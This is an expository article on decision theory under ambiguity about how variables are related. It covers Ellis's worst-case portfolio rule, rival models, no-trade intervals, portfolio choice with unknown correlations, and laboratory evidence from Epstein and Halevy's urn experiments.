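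In the other special case, the agent treats variables as independent by default but worries that this may be wrong. Suppose two bets belong to different classes, and the agent can choose between holding both and a lottery with the odds that the pair would have if they were independent. An agent of this kind finds the lottery at least as good. Ellis proves that, for a risk-averse agent with two classes, this holds exactly when Π contains the independent joint distribution. (The condition also covers lotteries over several pairs of bets.)

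The agent in the temperature example is also of this type, since their range includes r = 1/4. The lottery version of holding both bets is worth 13.90, the same as the bets themselves. The lottery version of the short position is worth 8.54, compared with 7.07 for the position itself.

### Starting with known marginals

Ellis infers from the agent's choices which variables the agent treats as separate. It is more common to take the variables as given. Bauch and Hartmann (2025), in *Dependence uncertainty*, do this and make much weaker assumptions about how the agent responds to doubt. In their example, a government's reform will succeed only if the opposition supports it and public protest is weak. Opposition support has probability 2/3 and weak protest has probability 1/4. The chance of success is 1/6 if the two are independent, but could be anything from 0 to 1/4 if independence isn't assumed.

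For each act f, Bauch and Hartmann calculate the lowest and highest expected utility over all joint distributions with the right marginals. The value of f is

V(f) = α(f) × lowest + (1 − α(f)) × highest,

where α(f) is between 0 and 1 and may differ from one act to another. The main axiom applies independence only to acts for which the relation can't matter to any expected-utility maximiser. These are acts that depend on one variable, and mixtures of such acts. Another axiom keeps the value of every other act between its worst and best cases.

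Because α can vary freely, the theory rules out very little. It includes agents who are cautious in Ellis's way, and also agents who are optimistic about some relations and pessimistic about others. But it doesn't allow a spread-averse agent to strictly prefer b to the short position. For any r from 0 to 1/2, the short position is worth between 7.07 and 10, and b is worth 7.07. The obstacle is therefore the assumption that the agent knows both marginals, not Ellis's focus on the worst case.

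An agent who considers every joint distribution and expects the worst would treat the reform as certain to fail. This seems too cautious for a government that has no particular reason to think support and weak protest exclude each other. Bauch and Hartmann therefore also allow the agent to use a smaller set of priors.

An axiom called subspace separation rules out such doubt for a worst-case agent. Suppose an agent prefers one act to another, and both depend only on the first variable. The axiom requires the preference to stay the same if both acts count only when some event involving the other variables occurs, and the agent otherwise gets a fixed outcome. A worst-case agent who satisfies this axiom must be certain that the variables are independent.

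The agent with the linked coins fails this test. Suppose they are risk neutral and think the probability of two heads is between 0.15 and 0.35. They prefer a bet that pays $100 if the first coin lands heads, which is worth $50, to a sure $45. But if both options pay only when the second coin lands heads, the bet is worth $15 in the worst case and the $45 is worth $22.50, so they prefer the $45. Someone certain that the probability was 0.15 would make the same choices, so this reversal doesn't prove that the agent is in doubt.

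### When alike does not mean identical

Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, start from repeated experiments, such as draws from several urns. An agent who knows the same things about each urn shouldn't care about the order of the results. De Finetti showed that if such an agent has a single probability measure, they act as if every draw had the same unknown chance p of being red, independently of the others once p is known. Epstein and Seo object that this makes the agent completely confident that the urns are identical, when they only lack evidence that the urns differ.

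*Ambiguous Correlation* (Epstein and Halevy, 2017) shows that keeping the common p but giving the agent several priors over it doesn't capture doubt about how the urns are related. If two urns have the same share p of red balls, the chance of drawing the same colour from both is p² + (1 − p)². This is at least 1/2 for every p, so under every prior "same" is at least as likely as a fair coin landing heads. If the agent dislikes unknown urns, and so would rather bet on a fair coin than on red from the first urn, they must also prefer betting on "same" to betting on red. The model therefore can't describe someone who dislikes unknown urns but dislikes an unknown relation even more.

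One of Epstein and Seo's models has this limitation. Another allows doubt about whether the urns are identical, and its formula resembles Ellis's. But Ellis's agent is unsure only about how the urns are related, while Epstein and Seo's may also be unsure about each urn. Epstein and Halevy also complain that Epstein and Seo's axioms are less transparent than a simple choice between betting on one urn and betting on two.

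### Giving probabilities to the possible relations

Epstein and Halevy's own model lets the agent assign a probability to every possible relation but dislike some sources of uncertainty more than others. It builds on work by Haluk Ergin and Faruk Gul (2009). Suppose there are two urns, each with two balls that may be red or black. The agent thinks the urns are equally likely to have the same contents or opposite contents, where "opposite" means that one urn has as many red balls as the other has black. They also think the first urn is equally likely to hold zero, one or two red balls.

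If the contents are the same, a bet on "same" wins with probability 1, 1/2 or 1, depending on the share of red, and the average is 5/6. If the contents are opposite, it wins with probability 0, 1/2 or 0, and the average is 1/6. An agent who isn't bothered by either kind of uncertainty averages these two numbers and gets 1/2. An agent who dislikes not knowing the relation might average their square roots and square the result, which gives 0.44. The relation doesn't affect a bet on red from the first urn, so this agent still values that bet at 1/2. The same method can represent a dislike of not knowing what the urns contain.

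| What the agent dislikes | Value of a dollar on red | Value of a dollar on "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the relation | $0.50 | $0.44 |
| Not knowing the contents | $0.32 | $0.43 |
| Both, equally | $0.32 | $0.32 |

A bet on black has the same value as a bet on red, and a bet on "different" has the same value as a bet on "same". The agent prefers to bet on a single urn exactly when they dislike uncertainty about the relation more than uncertainty about the contents.

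This agent assigns a probability to every event but treats bets with the same odds differently, as does Chew and Sagi's agent, who prefers one source of uncertainty to another. So people who avoid bets on how variables are related may still assign probabilities to those relations.

A weakness of such models is that they can fit almost anything. Evren (2024), in *Second-Order Representations*, notes that without limits on the agent's beliefs about which probabilities are correct, any rational agent who prefers more money to less fits some model of this kind. Ergin and Gul get a more definite theory with axioms like those of Machina and Schmeidler, but Ergin and Gul's axioms concern bets on which probability distribution is the true one, and such bets are hard to observe.

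This approach makes a different prediction about the temperature bets. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities to the values of r from 0 to 1/4 and averages over them, however cautiously. If they give any weight to values above zero, they must prefer the short position to b, because it is better at those values and no worse at zero. Ellis's agent is indifferent because they look only at r = 0, even if they consider it very unlikely.

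### Departures from independence, and mixtures that hurt

Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin studied people who combine information from several sources. Their agent takes independent sources as a benchmark, considers every joint distribution close enough to it, and judges each action by the worst of them. A single number, the "correlation capacity", limits how far these distributions can be from independence. This makes the model easier to apply than Ellis's, in which the set of priors can have any shape. But Levy and Razin assume the form of the agent's preferences, whereas Ellis derives it from axioms.

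Starting from independence also affects which mistakes the agent can guard against. As a simple version, suppose the agent in the temperature example lets the probability of each combination differ by at most a fifth from its value under independence. Their range for r is then 0.2 to 0.3, so they allow for some departure from independence but never consider the true relation. They prefer the cash to holding both bets, but they value the short position at 8.24 and so strictly prefer it to b.

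Youngsoo Heo questions another feature of Ellis's rule, namely that tossing a coin to choose between two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. In *Essays On Economic Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2021), Heo argues that people may avoid acts that depend on several issues because it is harder to form beliefs about several issues together than about each one separately. Ellis explains that such a person may strictly prefer an act that depends on one issue to a mixture of that act with an equally good one that depends on another issue.

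For example, suppose rain tomorrow and a rise in a share price each have probability 1/2, and a bet on either pays $100. A person can bet on rain, or let a coin toss tomorrow evening decide which of the two bets counts. If r is the probability that both events occur, the mixture wins with probability r + (1 − 2r)/2, which is 1/2 for every r. How the events are related therefore doesn't affect the odds, and Bauch and Hartmann's axioms require the person to be indifferent. A person who prefers the simple bet may not have noticed that r cancels out, or may dislike having to think about two issues. Heo's objection is therefore serious if the rule is meant to describe people who find relations confusing. It is weaker if the rule is meant as advice, because someone who does the calculation has no reason to worry about how the events are related.

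### Leaving some portfolios unranked

All the rules so far require the agent to rank every pair of options. Truman Bewley proposed in the 1980s that an agent with several priors might rank one option above another only when all the priors agree. Ellis gives a version for portfolios. It keeps the full independence axiom and weak monotonicity, but requires the agent to rank every pair only among lotteries over single assets. The agent then has a set of priors, as before, and finds p at least as good as q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every prior.

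With a concave utility function, such an agent can rank both pairs of options in the temperature example, although Ellis suggests they might be unable to. Under every prior, holding both bets is no better than the cash, and the short position is no worse than b. The agent strictly prefers the short position to b. They are unable to compare two options only when one is better under some priors and the other is better under others, as with the two stocks and the funds. Predicting what the agent then does requires an extra assumption, for example that they stay with whatever they already have.

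The table below compares the predictions, using the same square-root utility throughout. The agent with one joint distribution has r = 1/4 for the temperature bets and r = 0.35 for the stocks. The agent who averages cautiously over relations thinks r is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.35 for the stocks.

| Rule | Cash or both temperature bets | b or the short position | Funds or stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
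| One joint distribution | Cash | Short position | A fund in one choice, stocks in the other |
| Ellis: worst case, with the truth in the set | Cash | Indifferent | Funds both times |
| Worst case close to independence | Cash | Short position | Funds both times |
| Cautious average over relations | Cash | Short position | Funds both times |
| Bewley: all priors must agree | Cash | Short position | Unable to rank |

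The choice between cash and both bets can't separate these rules, and the choice between funds and stocks doesn't separate the three in the middle. The choice between b and the short position picks out Ellis's rule, but an experimenter can't easily observe indifference. Adding a dollar to b's payoff in every state would help, since it raises b's value to 7.59. Ellis's agent then takes b, while the agent who stays close to independence still takes the short position, which they value at 8.24.

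## When does such an agent refuse both sides of a trade, and what else could explain it?

An agent who isn't sure how two variables are related, and who expects the worst, may turn down both a bet on the relation and the opposite bet. Ellis mentions that people may do this when they know they don't understand a trade. In a market, this refusal takes the form of a no-trade interval, a range of prices at which the agent will neither buy nor sell an asset.

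Suppose a ticket pays $100 if two variables match, as the linked coins do when they land alike. A risk-neutral agent owns no tickets and thinks the chance of a match could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent can buy a ticket or sell one short, which means taking the price now and paying $100 if the variables match.

| Price | Worst expected profit from buying | Worst expected profit from selling |
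|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | −$70 |
| $50 | −$30 | −$30 |
| $90 | −$70 | $10 |

The agent buys below $20, sells above $80 and does neither in between. If they had a single probability for a match, their expected profits from buying and selling at the same price would add up to zero, so they could never expect to lose from both. But this agent assumes the worst case for each trade, so they judge the purchase by a match chance of 0.2 and the sale by a chance of 0.8.

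The refusal also depends on what the agent already owns. If a friend gives them a ticket, they value it at $20 and will sell it for $21, but they would not have bought it at that price. An agent who follows Bewley's rule keeps what they have unless every prior favours a change, so they would refuse to sell the ticket at any price up to $80.

### One price or a range of prices

Dow and Werlang (1992) give the standard account of no-trade intervals in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*. They consider an investor whose initial wealth is certain and who uses Schmeidler's decision rule, in which the weights of an event and its complement can sum to less than 1. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, illustrate the result with an asset that pays $1 in a low state and $3 in a high state. A risk-neutral investor gives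 the low state a weight of 0.3 and the high state 0.4.

- A buyer gets at least $1, and gives the possible extra $2 a weight of 0.4, so the asset is worth 1 + 0.4 × 2 = $1.80 to them.
- A short seller owes at most $3, and gives the possible saving of $2 a weight of 0.3, so they want at least 3 − 0.3 × 2 = $2.40.

The investor neither buys nor sells at prices between $1.80 and $2.40. A worst-case investor who thought the chance of the high state was between 0.4 and 0.7 would refuse to trade over the same interval.

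An expected-utility agent whose utility function has no kinks refuses both sides of a trade at only one price, if they can trade any amount. Suppose an investor with $1,000 and logarithmic utility gives a match a probability of 1/2, and a ticket that pays $100 on a match costs $49. Buying a whole ticket has an expected profit of $1, but the risk means that it would slightly lower the investor's expected utility, as would selling one short. They would still buy a tenth of a ticket, because that cuts the expected profit to a tenth but cuts the reduction in expected utility due to risk to about a hundredth. At any price below $50 they would buy some small enough amount, and at any price above $50 they would sell some. So an experimenter who offers only whole tickets could mistake ordinary risk aversion for a no-trade interval.

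To refuse both sides of a trade, the agent must also know the price before deciding. A limit order is an instruction to a broker to buy only if the price is below a stated level, or to sell only if it is above one, so traders who use limit orders commit themselves before they know the price. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) prove in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* that when traders can use such orders, an ambiguity-averse trader invests as some expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk would.

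For example, suppose the price of the match ticket will be a random number between $0 and $100, with every price equally likely. If the agent orders a purchase below $20 and a sale above $80, their expected profit is $16. If they order a purchase below $50 and a sale above $50, it is $25. Neither figure depends on the chance of a match, because a higher chance helps the purchases exactly as much as it hurts the sales. The worst case is therefore no worse than any other, and the agent chooses the second plan, as would someone who gave a match a probability of 1/2. The same agent would refuse both to buy and to sell if they had to respond to a known price of $50 on its own.

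### Two assets that always pay the same

Ellis applies the idea to a trader who doesn't see that two assets are identical. There are two states, A and B, and assets β and β′ both pay 1 in B and nothing in A. The trader understands how β is related to their wealth but is unsure about β′.

For example, suppose the states are equally likely, the trader has logarithmic utility, and their wealth will be 1 in state A and 2 in state B. An extra unit of money is then worth 1 in state A and 1/2 in state B, for small amounts. Buying a little of β adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to expected utility per unit bought. Paying a price q in both states costs q × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3q/4. The two are equal when q is 1/3, so this is the only price at which the trader neither buys nor sells β. (The formula for this price in the 2021 version of the paper contains a slip. It uses the value of money in state A in the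 numerator instead of state B, which would give 2/3. An asset that pays 1 in state A also costs 2/3, and the two prices have to add up to 1.)

For β′, the trader considers the possibility that it might pay in state A. Let r be the probability of this.

| | β′ pays 1 | β′ pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth is 1 | r | 1/2 − r |
| Wealth is 2 | 1/2 − r | r |

The true value of r is zero, but the trader thinks it could be anything up to 1/4, the value at which β′ would be independent of their wealth. Buying a little of β′ adds r × 1 + (1/2 − r) × 1/2 = 1/4 + r/2 to expected utility per unit. Dividing by 3/4 gives the no-trade price for each r:

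1/3 + 2r/3.

For a trader considering buying β′, the worst case is r = 0, because β′ then pays only when they are already well off, so they buy only below 1/3. For short selling, the worst case is r = 1/4, because they may then have to pay out when they are poor, so they sell only above 1/2. At any price from 1/3 to 1/2, they neither buy nor short β′.

A trader who uses a single wrong value of r would misprice β′ but would still have only one no-trade price. At r = 1/8, for example, they would buy β′ below 5/12 and short it above that price.

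The interval for β′ exists only because the trader's wealth differs between the two states. If the trader had the same wealth in both, money would be equally valuable in each, so r wouldn't affect the value of a small trade and the trader would have a single price of 1/2. Dow and Werlang's investor starts with certain wealth, and their interval arises because the investor is unsure of the chance that the asset will pay. That interval can disappear once the investor holds some of the asset, as it does for the agent with the gift ticket. Ellis notes that his own interval appears for almost any holdings of the assets that the trader understands.

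If β sells for 1/3 and β′ for 0.45, anyone who knows that they are identical can buy β, short β′ and keep a sure profit of about 0.12. Ellis's trader doesn't make this trade, because they fear that the two payments might not cancel out. Ellis suggests that such doubts may help explain why sure profits of this kind sometimes persist in markets. He also suggests that they contribute to home bias, investors' tendency to hold mostly domestic shares, and to many people's decision to hold no shares at all. An investor may understand how domestic companies are related to one another and to the investor's own income, but not how foreign companies are related to either.

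The example has only one trader, however. In a larger market, somebody who saw that β and β′ were identical could keep buying the cheaper one and shorting the other until the price gap closed. Doubt can therefore explain a lasting gap only if something also stops such traders from closing it. Doubt also explains home bias only partly, because a no-trade interval explains why people hold no foreign shares, but many investors hold some, though fewer than standard theory recommends.

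### Choosing shares when correlations are unknown

Several economists have asked how doubt about correlations affects a whole portfolio. Liu and Zeng (2016), in *Correlation Ambiguity*, consider an investor who wants a high average return and low variance. The investor knows each share's average return and variance but only a range for each correlation, and chooses the portfolio that does best under the least favourable correlations in those ranges.

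With two shares, the solution depends on their Sharpe ratios. A share's Sharpe ratio is its average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of its return. Call the ratios s₁ and s₂, with s₁ > s₂ ≥ 0, and let ρ be the correlation. The value of the best portfolio for a given ρ is proportional to

s₁² + (s₂ − ρs₁)²/(1 − ρ²).

The first term is what the investor can get from the first share alone, and the second is what they gain by also trading the other share. This gain is zero when ρ = s₂/s₁, because the second share is then equivalent to a holding of the first plus extra risk that earns no reward. If the investor's range for ρ includes s₂/s₁, that correlation is the worst case, and they hold only the first share. They buy both shares if the whole range lies below s₂/s₁, and buy the first and short the second if it lies above.

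Suppose the first share has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the second has a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The investor then neither buys nor shorts the second share if its Sharpe ratio is between 0.1 and 0.4. This no-trade interval corresponds to an average return between 2% and 8% above the safe rate. An investor who was sure that the correlation was 0.5 would hold none of the second share only if its average return were exactly 5% above the safe rate.

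This investor always holds at least one share, however large their doubts about correlation. Liu and Zeng contrast this with doubt about average returns, which can lead people to hold no shares. Doubt about correlation can increase the total amount that someone invests in shares. In one example, an investor who knows that the correlation is 0.82 puts 1.81 into one share and 0.04 into another. An investor who thinks it could be anything from 0.6 to 0.85 puts 1.88 into the first share and nothing into the second. To explain why someone holds no shares at all, we would need a further source of doubt, such as how shares are related to the person's wages. Ellis's example allows for this, because the trader starts with uncertain wealth.

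Liu and Zeng also applied their model to 100 randomly chosen companies from the S&P 500. They estimated the correlations from past returns and let the investor consider every value within the 95% confidence intervals. On average, the investor held shares in about 20 of the 100 companies. An investor with no doubt about the correlations would have held all 100. Ordinary statistical error is therefore large enough to matter to a worst-case investor, but the calculation isn't evidence about whether real investors think this way.

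*Limited participation under ambiguity of correlation* (Huang, Zhang and Zhu, 2017) studies how such investors affect prices. In its model, naive investors stay out of some assets to avoid doubt about correlation, and the lower-quality asset earns a positive excess return. *Asset allocation, limited participation and flight-to-quality under ambiguity of correlation* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) models three types of trader and finds that those with more information might not hold more risky assets than the others, so we can't infer from a small holding that its owner knows little.

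Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Portfolio Concentration, Portfolio Inertia, and Ambiguous Correlation*, extended the analysis to any number of shares. When the doubt is large enough, the investor holds only the share with the highest Sharpe ratio. The investor also keeps the same portfolio when the other shares' prospects change within certain limits, just as the investor in the two-share example ignores a change from 3% to 7% in the second share's average return. Neither result holds for an investor who assigns probabilities to the possible correlations and averages over them cautiously, using a smooth function. This investor adjusts the portfolio after even a slight change in a share's prospects.

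Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that fits their model. Most individual investors in one sample from the 1990s held fewer than ten stocks. Among nearly 7,000 retirement accounts between 1994 and 1998, most had either all or none of their money in stocks, and their owners seldom made changes. But none of this evidence measures what people believed about correlations, and fees or inattention could also explain why people hold few stocks and rarely trade. The accounts with no stocks are also hard to reconcile with the model, in which the investor always holds at least one.

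*Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles* reports a more direct measure of these attitudes, from a representative survey of American households that included questions based on Ellsberg's urns. People who disliked the unknown urn more were less likely to own shares and held fewer foreign ones. Those who did own shares tended to have less diversified portfolios. But the questions were about the contents of a single urn, so the answers don't show whether doubt about how shares are related affects these choices.

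Investors can also avoid the problem by buying an index fund, as in Ellis and Piccione's example. Hirshleifer, Huang and Teoh show in *Model Uncertainty, Ambiguity Aversion, and Market Participation* (2017) that ambiguity-averse investors will hold a suitable fund if one is available, and so take part in every asset market. They conclude that ambiguity aversion alone doesn't explain why people stay out of some markets.

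### Refusing both sides of a fair coin

Hugo gives every event a probability, but he has no-trade intervals too. Take a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. His utility is proportional to money, and he squares the probability of the better outcome, so he values the ticket at $100 × (1/2)², or $25. If he sells it short, he will pay out either $100 or nothing. He starts from the worse outcome, −$100, and gives the possible saving of $100 a weight of (1/2)², so the short position is worth −$75 to him. He therefore buys below $25, sells above $75 and does neither in between, although he knows the odds exactly. The interval remains if he is offered a hundredth of a ticket, with all these amounts divided by a hundred.

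Uzi Segal and Avia Spivak described this attitude in 1990 and called it first-order risk aversion. The amount Hugo would pay to avoid a small risk is proportional to the size of the risk. For someone with smooth expected utility, the amount is proportional to the square of the size, so it is negligible for small trades. Mukerji and Tallon (2003) point out in *Ellsberg's 2-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity* that many theories in which agents have probabilities allow first-order risk aversion.

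Chateauneuf and Ventura show that an agent who weights events like Dow and Werlang's investor has a no-trade range for every asset exactly when their utility function is concave and their weights for any event and its complement add up to at most 1. The agent buys below this range and sells above it. Hugo meets the condition, since his weights for heads and tails add up to 1/2. So do some investors whose weights fit no probability measure. We therefore can't tell from a single no-trade range whether an agent has probabilities.

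Mukerji and Tallon found that we can learn more by comparing two assets that have the same possible payoffs but depend on different events. Suppose the agent's no-trade interval for the first asset lies strictly inside the interval for the second, or the first asset has a single no-trade price inside the second's interval. The agent must then prefer betting on the first event to betting on the second, and betting against the first to betting against the second. People make the same kind of choice when they prefer to bet on Ellsberg's known urn whichever colour wins. A probabilistically sophisticated agent can't have these preferences.

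Hugo's intervals for a $100 ticket never fit inside one another, because both ends rise with the probability he gives the event. If that probability is p, the interval runs from 100p² to 100(1 − (1 − p)²). When p is 0.6, it runs from $36 to $84, and both ends are higher than for the fair coin.

We can look for doubt about how variables are related by comparing the match ticket with a ticket on one of the two variables. The agent with the linked coins has a single price of $50 for a ticket on the first coin, and this price lies inside their interval of $20 to $80 for a match. But an agent who has a probability for a match could show the same pattern. They might give heads and a match each a probability of 1/2 but apply Hugo's rule only to match tickets, just as Chew and Sagi's agent treats two bags differently. Their interval for a match would then be $25 to $75, which also contains their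 $50 price for the coin ticket.

If a trader's wealth is certain, doubt about how Ellis's asset β′ is related to that wealth has no effect, and a trader like Ellis's has a single price of 1/2. Hugo refuses both sides at any price between 1/4 and 3/4, even when his wealth is certain.

An agent may be unsure of the relation without having a no-trade interval. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a match is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 and averages over the two cautiously, using smooth functions. They may prefer a bet on one coin to a bet on a match, but their caution has almost no effect on a small enough trade, so they have a single price of $50 for buying and selling. *Comment on "Ellsberg's two-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity"* (2008) gives a counterexample to Mukerji and Tallon's claim that anyone who makes the usual choices between Ellsberg's two urns must have a no-trade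 interval for the unknown one. It also supplies the missing axioms, which separate worst-case agents from those who average smoothly.

### When the other side may know more

An offer to trade can be bad news. If a stranger wants to sell you a ticket that pays if the variables match, you may wonder whether they already know that the variables don't. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in 1982 that if rational people have already made all the trades that benefit them both, and this is common knowledge, new private information won't lead them to trade again, because each will ask why the other is willing.

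Someone with a single probability measure can have the same interval as the worst-case agent. Suppose they give a match a probability of 1/2 and think there is a 60% chance that the other trader knows the result. An informed trader will offer to sell a ticket if there is no match and to buy one if there is. An uninformed trader is equally likely to offer either. The probability of an offer to sell is 1/2, and the probability of both an offer to sell and a match is 1/2 × 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.1. So after an offer to sell, the probability of a match is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. By the same reasoning, it is 0.8 after an offer to buy. A risk-neutral person will therefore buy only below $20 and sell only above $80.

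An experimenter can separate this fear from doubt about the relation by drawing the price at random and letting the subject buy, sell or do neither. The offer then gives no information about a match. Someone who was only afraid of a better-informed trader will now buy below $50 and sell above it, while the worst-case agent will still refuse both sides between $20 and $80. The subject should respond to one price at a time, because a whole schedule of orders could eliminate this range of refusals for the reason given earlier.

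The same fear might explain why people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn, because the experimenter may know what is in it. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) tested this by letting participants create the uncertainty themselves, so that nobody knew the result in advance. In the first experiment, 418 people in Zurich, split across 16 sessions, each chose one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to send to the others. Each could then bet on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the others had sent, and a winning bet paid €4. In 14 of the 16 sessions, participants preferred bets on the symbols to bets on the coin.

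In that experiment, participants stated how much they valued each bet but had no financial reason to answer carefully. In a second experiment with five sessions, participants made a real choice between the bets. For each person, the computer filled a virtual urn with the symbols the others had sent and drew one. Participants again favoured the symbols over the coin.

These results are the reverse of the usual ones, but they don't show that people are neutral towards ambiguity. In the first experiment, people tended to bet on the symbol they had sent, perhaps because they expected others to choose as they did. Someone who thought their symbol had a 60% chance of winning might bet on it despite disliking the unknown odds. Chen accepts that this explanation is possible and adds that some participants may have liked ambiguity.

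A 2015 experiment by Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets conflicts with Chen's evidence. They filled an urn by dropping balls through a board of nails, which student volunteers had hammered in without knowing what the board was for. Most subjects still avoided the unknown urn, about as often as in ordinary experiments. Chen suggests this may be because the instructions said the board was meant to make the contents unpredictable. Chen's participants chose between bets rather than responding to offers to buy or sell, and no bet depended on how two variables were related. The experiments are therefore evidence about the fear of informed opponents in general, but they do not measure how much that fear contributes to no-trade intervals.

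### Disliking unfamiliar subjects

Some people refuse to bet on subjects they know little about, whatever the odds. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky (1991) asked people to predict various events and say how confident they were, then let each person bet on either their prediction or a chance device with the same probability of winning. The choice typically depended on how much people felt they knew about the subject. Craig Fox and Tversky (1995) similarly offered bets on the temperature in a familiar city and in an unfamiliar one with a similar climate.

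Familiarity could also explain part of the household survey's results. People who disliked Ellsberg's unknown urn held fewer foreign shares but more shares in their employer. Doubt about how shares are related to wages is a poor explanation for the larger holdings in their employer, because it would give them a reason to avoid those shares. A preference for a company they knew explains these holdings more easily.

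We can separate unfamiliarity from doubt about the relation by matching an unfamiliar event with a fair coin. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the coin lands heads and it rains tomorrow in a distant city, or if the coin lands tails and it stays dry. Since the coin is independent of the weather, the ticket pays with probability 1/2 whatever the chance of rain. Someone who doubts only how variables are related has no reason to avoid it, but someone who dislikes betting on unfamiliar places may still refuse both sides. The opposite case is a match between two variables that the person knows well but has never thought of together. (If the relation itself feels unfamiliar, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.)

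The table gives the no-trade price or interval that each motive would produce by itself. Each ticket pays $100, and every agent except Hugo is risk neutral. All the agents assign a probability of 1/2 to a match between the two familiar variables, except the one who is unsure how those variables are related.

| Motive | Fair coin | Match, another trader makes the offer | Match, the agent chooses the side | Coin matched with distant weather |
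|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the relation | $50 | $20–$80 | $20–$80 | $50 |
| First-order risk aversion (Hugo) | $25–$75 | $25–$75 | $25–$75 | $25–$75 |
| Fear of a better-informed trader | $50 | $20–$80 | $50 | $50 |
| Dislike of unfamiliar subjects | $50 | $50 | $50 | An interval |

Real people may have more than one of these motives. Someone who applied Hugo's rule to each prior and expected the worst would have an interval of $25 to $75 for the coin and $4 to $96 for a match. They would have no single price for either ticket, but the coin's interval would still lie inside the match's interval.

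## Do people show doubt about how variables are related?

Epstein and Halevy looked for this doubt in the laboratory, using choices between simple bets instead of buying and selling prices. They ran three rounds of experiments at the University of British Columbia between 2013 and 2015. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the results in 2019, but the figures below are from the February 2017 working paper.

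### One urn or two

Subjects saw two urns, each holding two balls that could be red or black. They learned nothing else about the contents. Someone would then draw one ball from each urn. A subject could bet on the colour drawn from a single urn, or on whether the two drawn balls would have the same colour.

Suppose a subject prefers red from the first urn to "same", and black from the first urn to "different". No probability measure fits these choices, for the same reason as with the linked coins. The same is true if the subject is indifferent in one of the two comparisons, or if both preferences are reversed.

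The linked coins each had known odds, but here the chance of red is unknown too. The experiment therefore tests whether people dislike not knowing how the variables are related more than they dislike not knowing what is in an urn. Someone who dislikes both equally will be indifferent between all four bets, so their choices will look like those of someone who assigns a probability to every event.

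To tell a strict preference from indifference, Epstein and Halevy asked each question three times in the 2015 round, with slightly different prizes.

| Version | Prize for a bet on black | Prize for a bet on "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prizes | $25 | $25 |
| Extra dollar on "same" | $25 | $26 |
| Extra dollar on black | $26 | $25 |

If a subject bets on black even when "same" pays an extra dollar, they strictly prefer black. If they always choose the bet that pays the extra dollar, they may be indifferent or may have a preference too weak for the test to detect. The test can detect fairly weak preferences. A risk-neutral person who treats black as an even chance values the $25 bet at $12.50, so they will turn down $26 on "same" if they treat its chance as below 48.1%.

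Each subject answered six questions of this kind. Four compared a bet on a colour from one urn with a bet on "same" or "different". The other two, Ellsberg questions, compared a bet on a colour from an unknown urn with a bet on the same colour from a third urn known to hold one red and one black ball. Subjects chose which unknown urn to use for their single-urn bets, so they had less reason to suspect that the experimenter had rigged it.

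Only one question counted for payment, and each subject received its number in a sealed envelope before making any choices. This was meant to prevent hedging. Subjects who considered the questions together might have bet on red in one and black in another to protect themselves against an urn with few balls of one colour.

A separate group valued each bet through a choice list, making 20 choices between the bet and a sure amount that ranged from nothing to $25. The amount at which a subject switches to the sure money is roughly what the bet is worth to them. Epstein and Halevy counted a preference as strict only if the switching points for two bets were at least two lines apart, because a subject could produce a one-line gap just by breaking a tie differently in the two lists.

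### What the subjects chose

After excluding people whose answers were inconsistent, Epstein and Halevy had 129 subjects for the pairwise choices and 74 for the choice lists.

| Attitude to bets on the relation | Pairwise choices | Choice lists |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly avoids them | 25 | 25 |
| Strictly favours them | 10 | 18 |
| May avoid them slightly | 30 | 5 |
| May favour them slightly | 15 | 1 |
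| No clear preference | 15 | 17 |
| Treats "same" and "different" as unequally likely | 34 | 8 |

The first two rows are strict violations of probabilistic sophistication. In the pairwise choices, 35 of 129 people (27%) were in these rows, and most of them avoided bets on the relation. Another 45 leaned one way but not strongly enough to give up a dollar, so the true number could be from 35 to 80. With choice lists, 43 of 74 people (58%) were strict violators, but they split more evenly between avoiding and preferring bets on the relation. Epstein and Halevy have no firm explanation for the difference between the methods, but they suggest that the pairwise questions may have been harder, or that a list makes people combine their beliefs with the value of money in a way that a direct comparison doesn't.

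The people in the last row may have had a theory about how the urns were filled. For example, someone who thinks the urns were filled from a limited supply of red balls will expect them to differ. This theory seems to have been more common than its opposite. In the two earlier rounds, which asked subjects to choose directly between "same" and "different", 33 of 111 people strictly preferred "different" and 7 strictly preferred "same".

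When people made pairwise choices, violations were more common in the Ellsberg questions than in the questions about one urn or two. In the Ellsberg questions, 63 of 129 subjects (49%) strictly violated probabilistic sophistication, and all but three of them avoided the unknown urn. With choice lists, 40 of 74 (54%) did, and 30 of those avoided the unknown urn. The Ellsberg questions offer a bet with known odds, which anyone who dislikes unknown odds can choose, whereas every option in the questions about one urn or two has unknown odds.

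People who showed one kind of violation did not reliably show the other. In the pairwise choices, 20 of the 63 people who violated probabilistic sophistication in the Ellsberg questions (32%) also did so in the questions about one urn or two, compared with 15 of the other 66 (23%). That gap could easily be due to chance. With choice lists, the figures were 28 of 40 (70%) and 15 of 34 (44%), a statistically significant difference. (One passage in the working paper has 25 instead of 28, but its table has 28, which fits the reported significance test.) Some subjects did not mind an urn with unknown contents, or even liked it, but still avoided bets on how two such urns were related.

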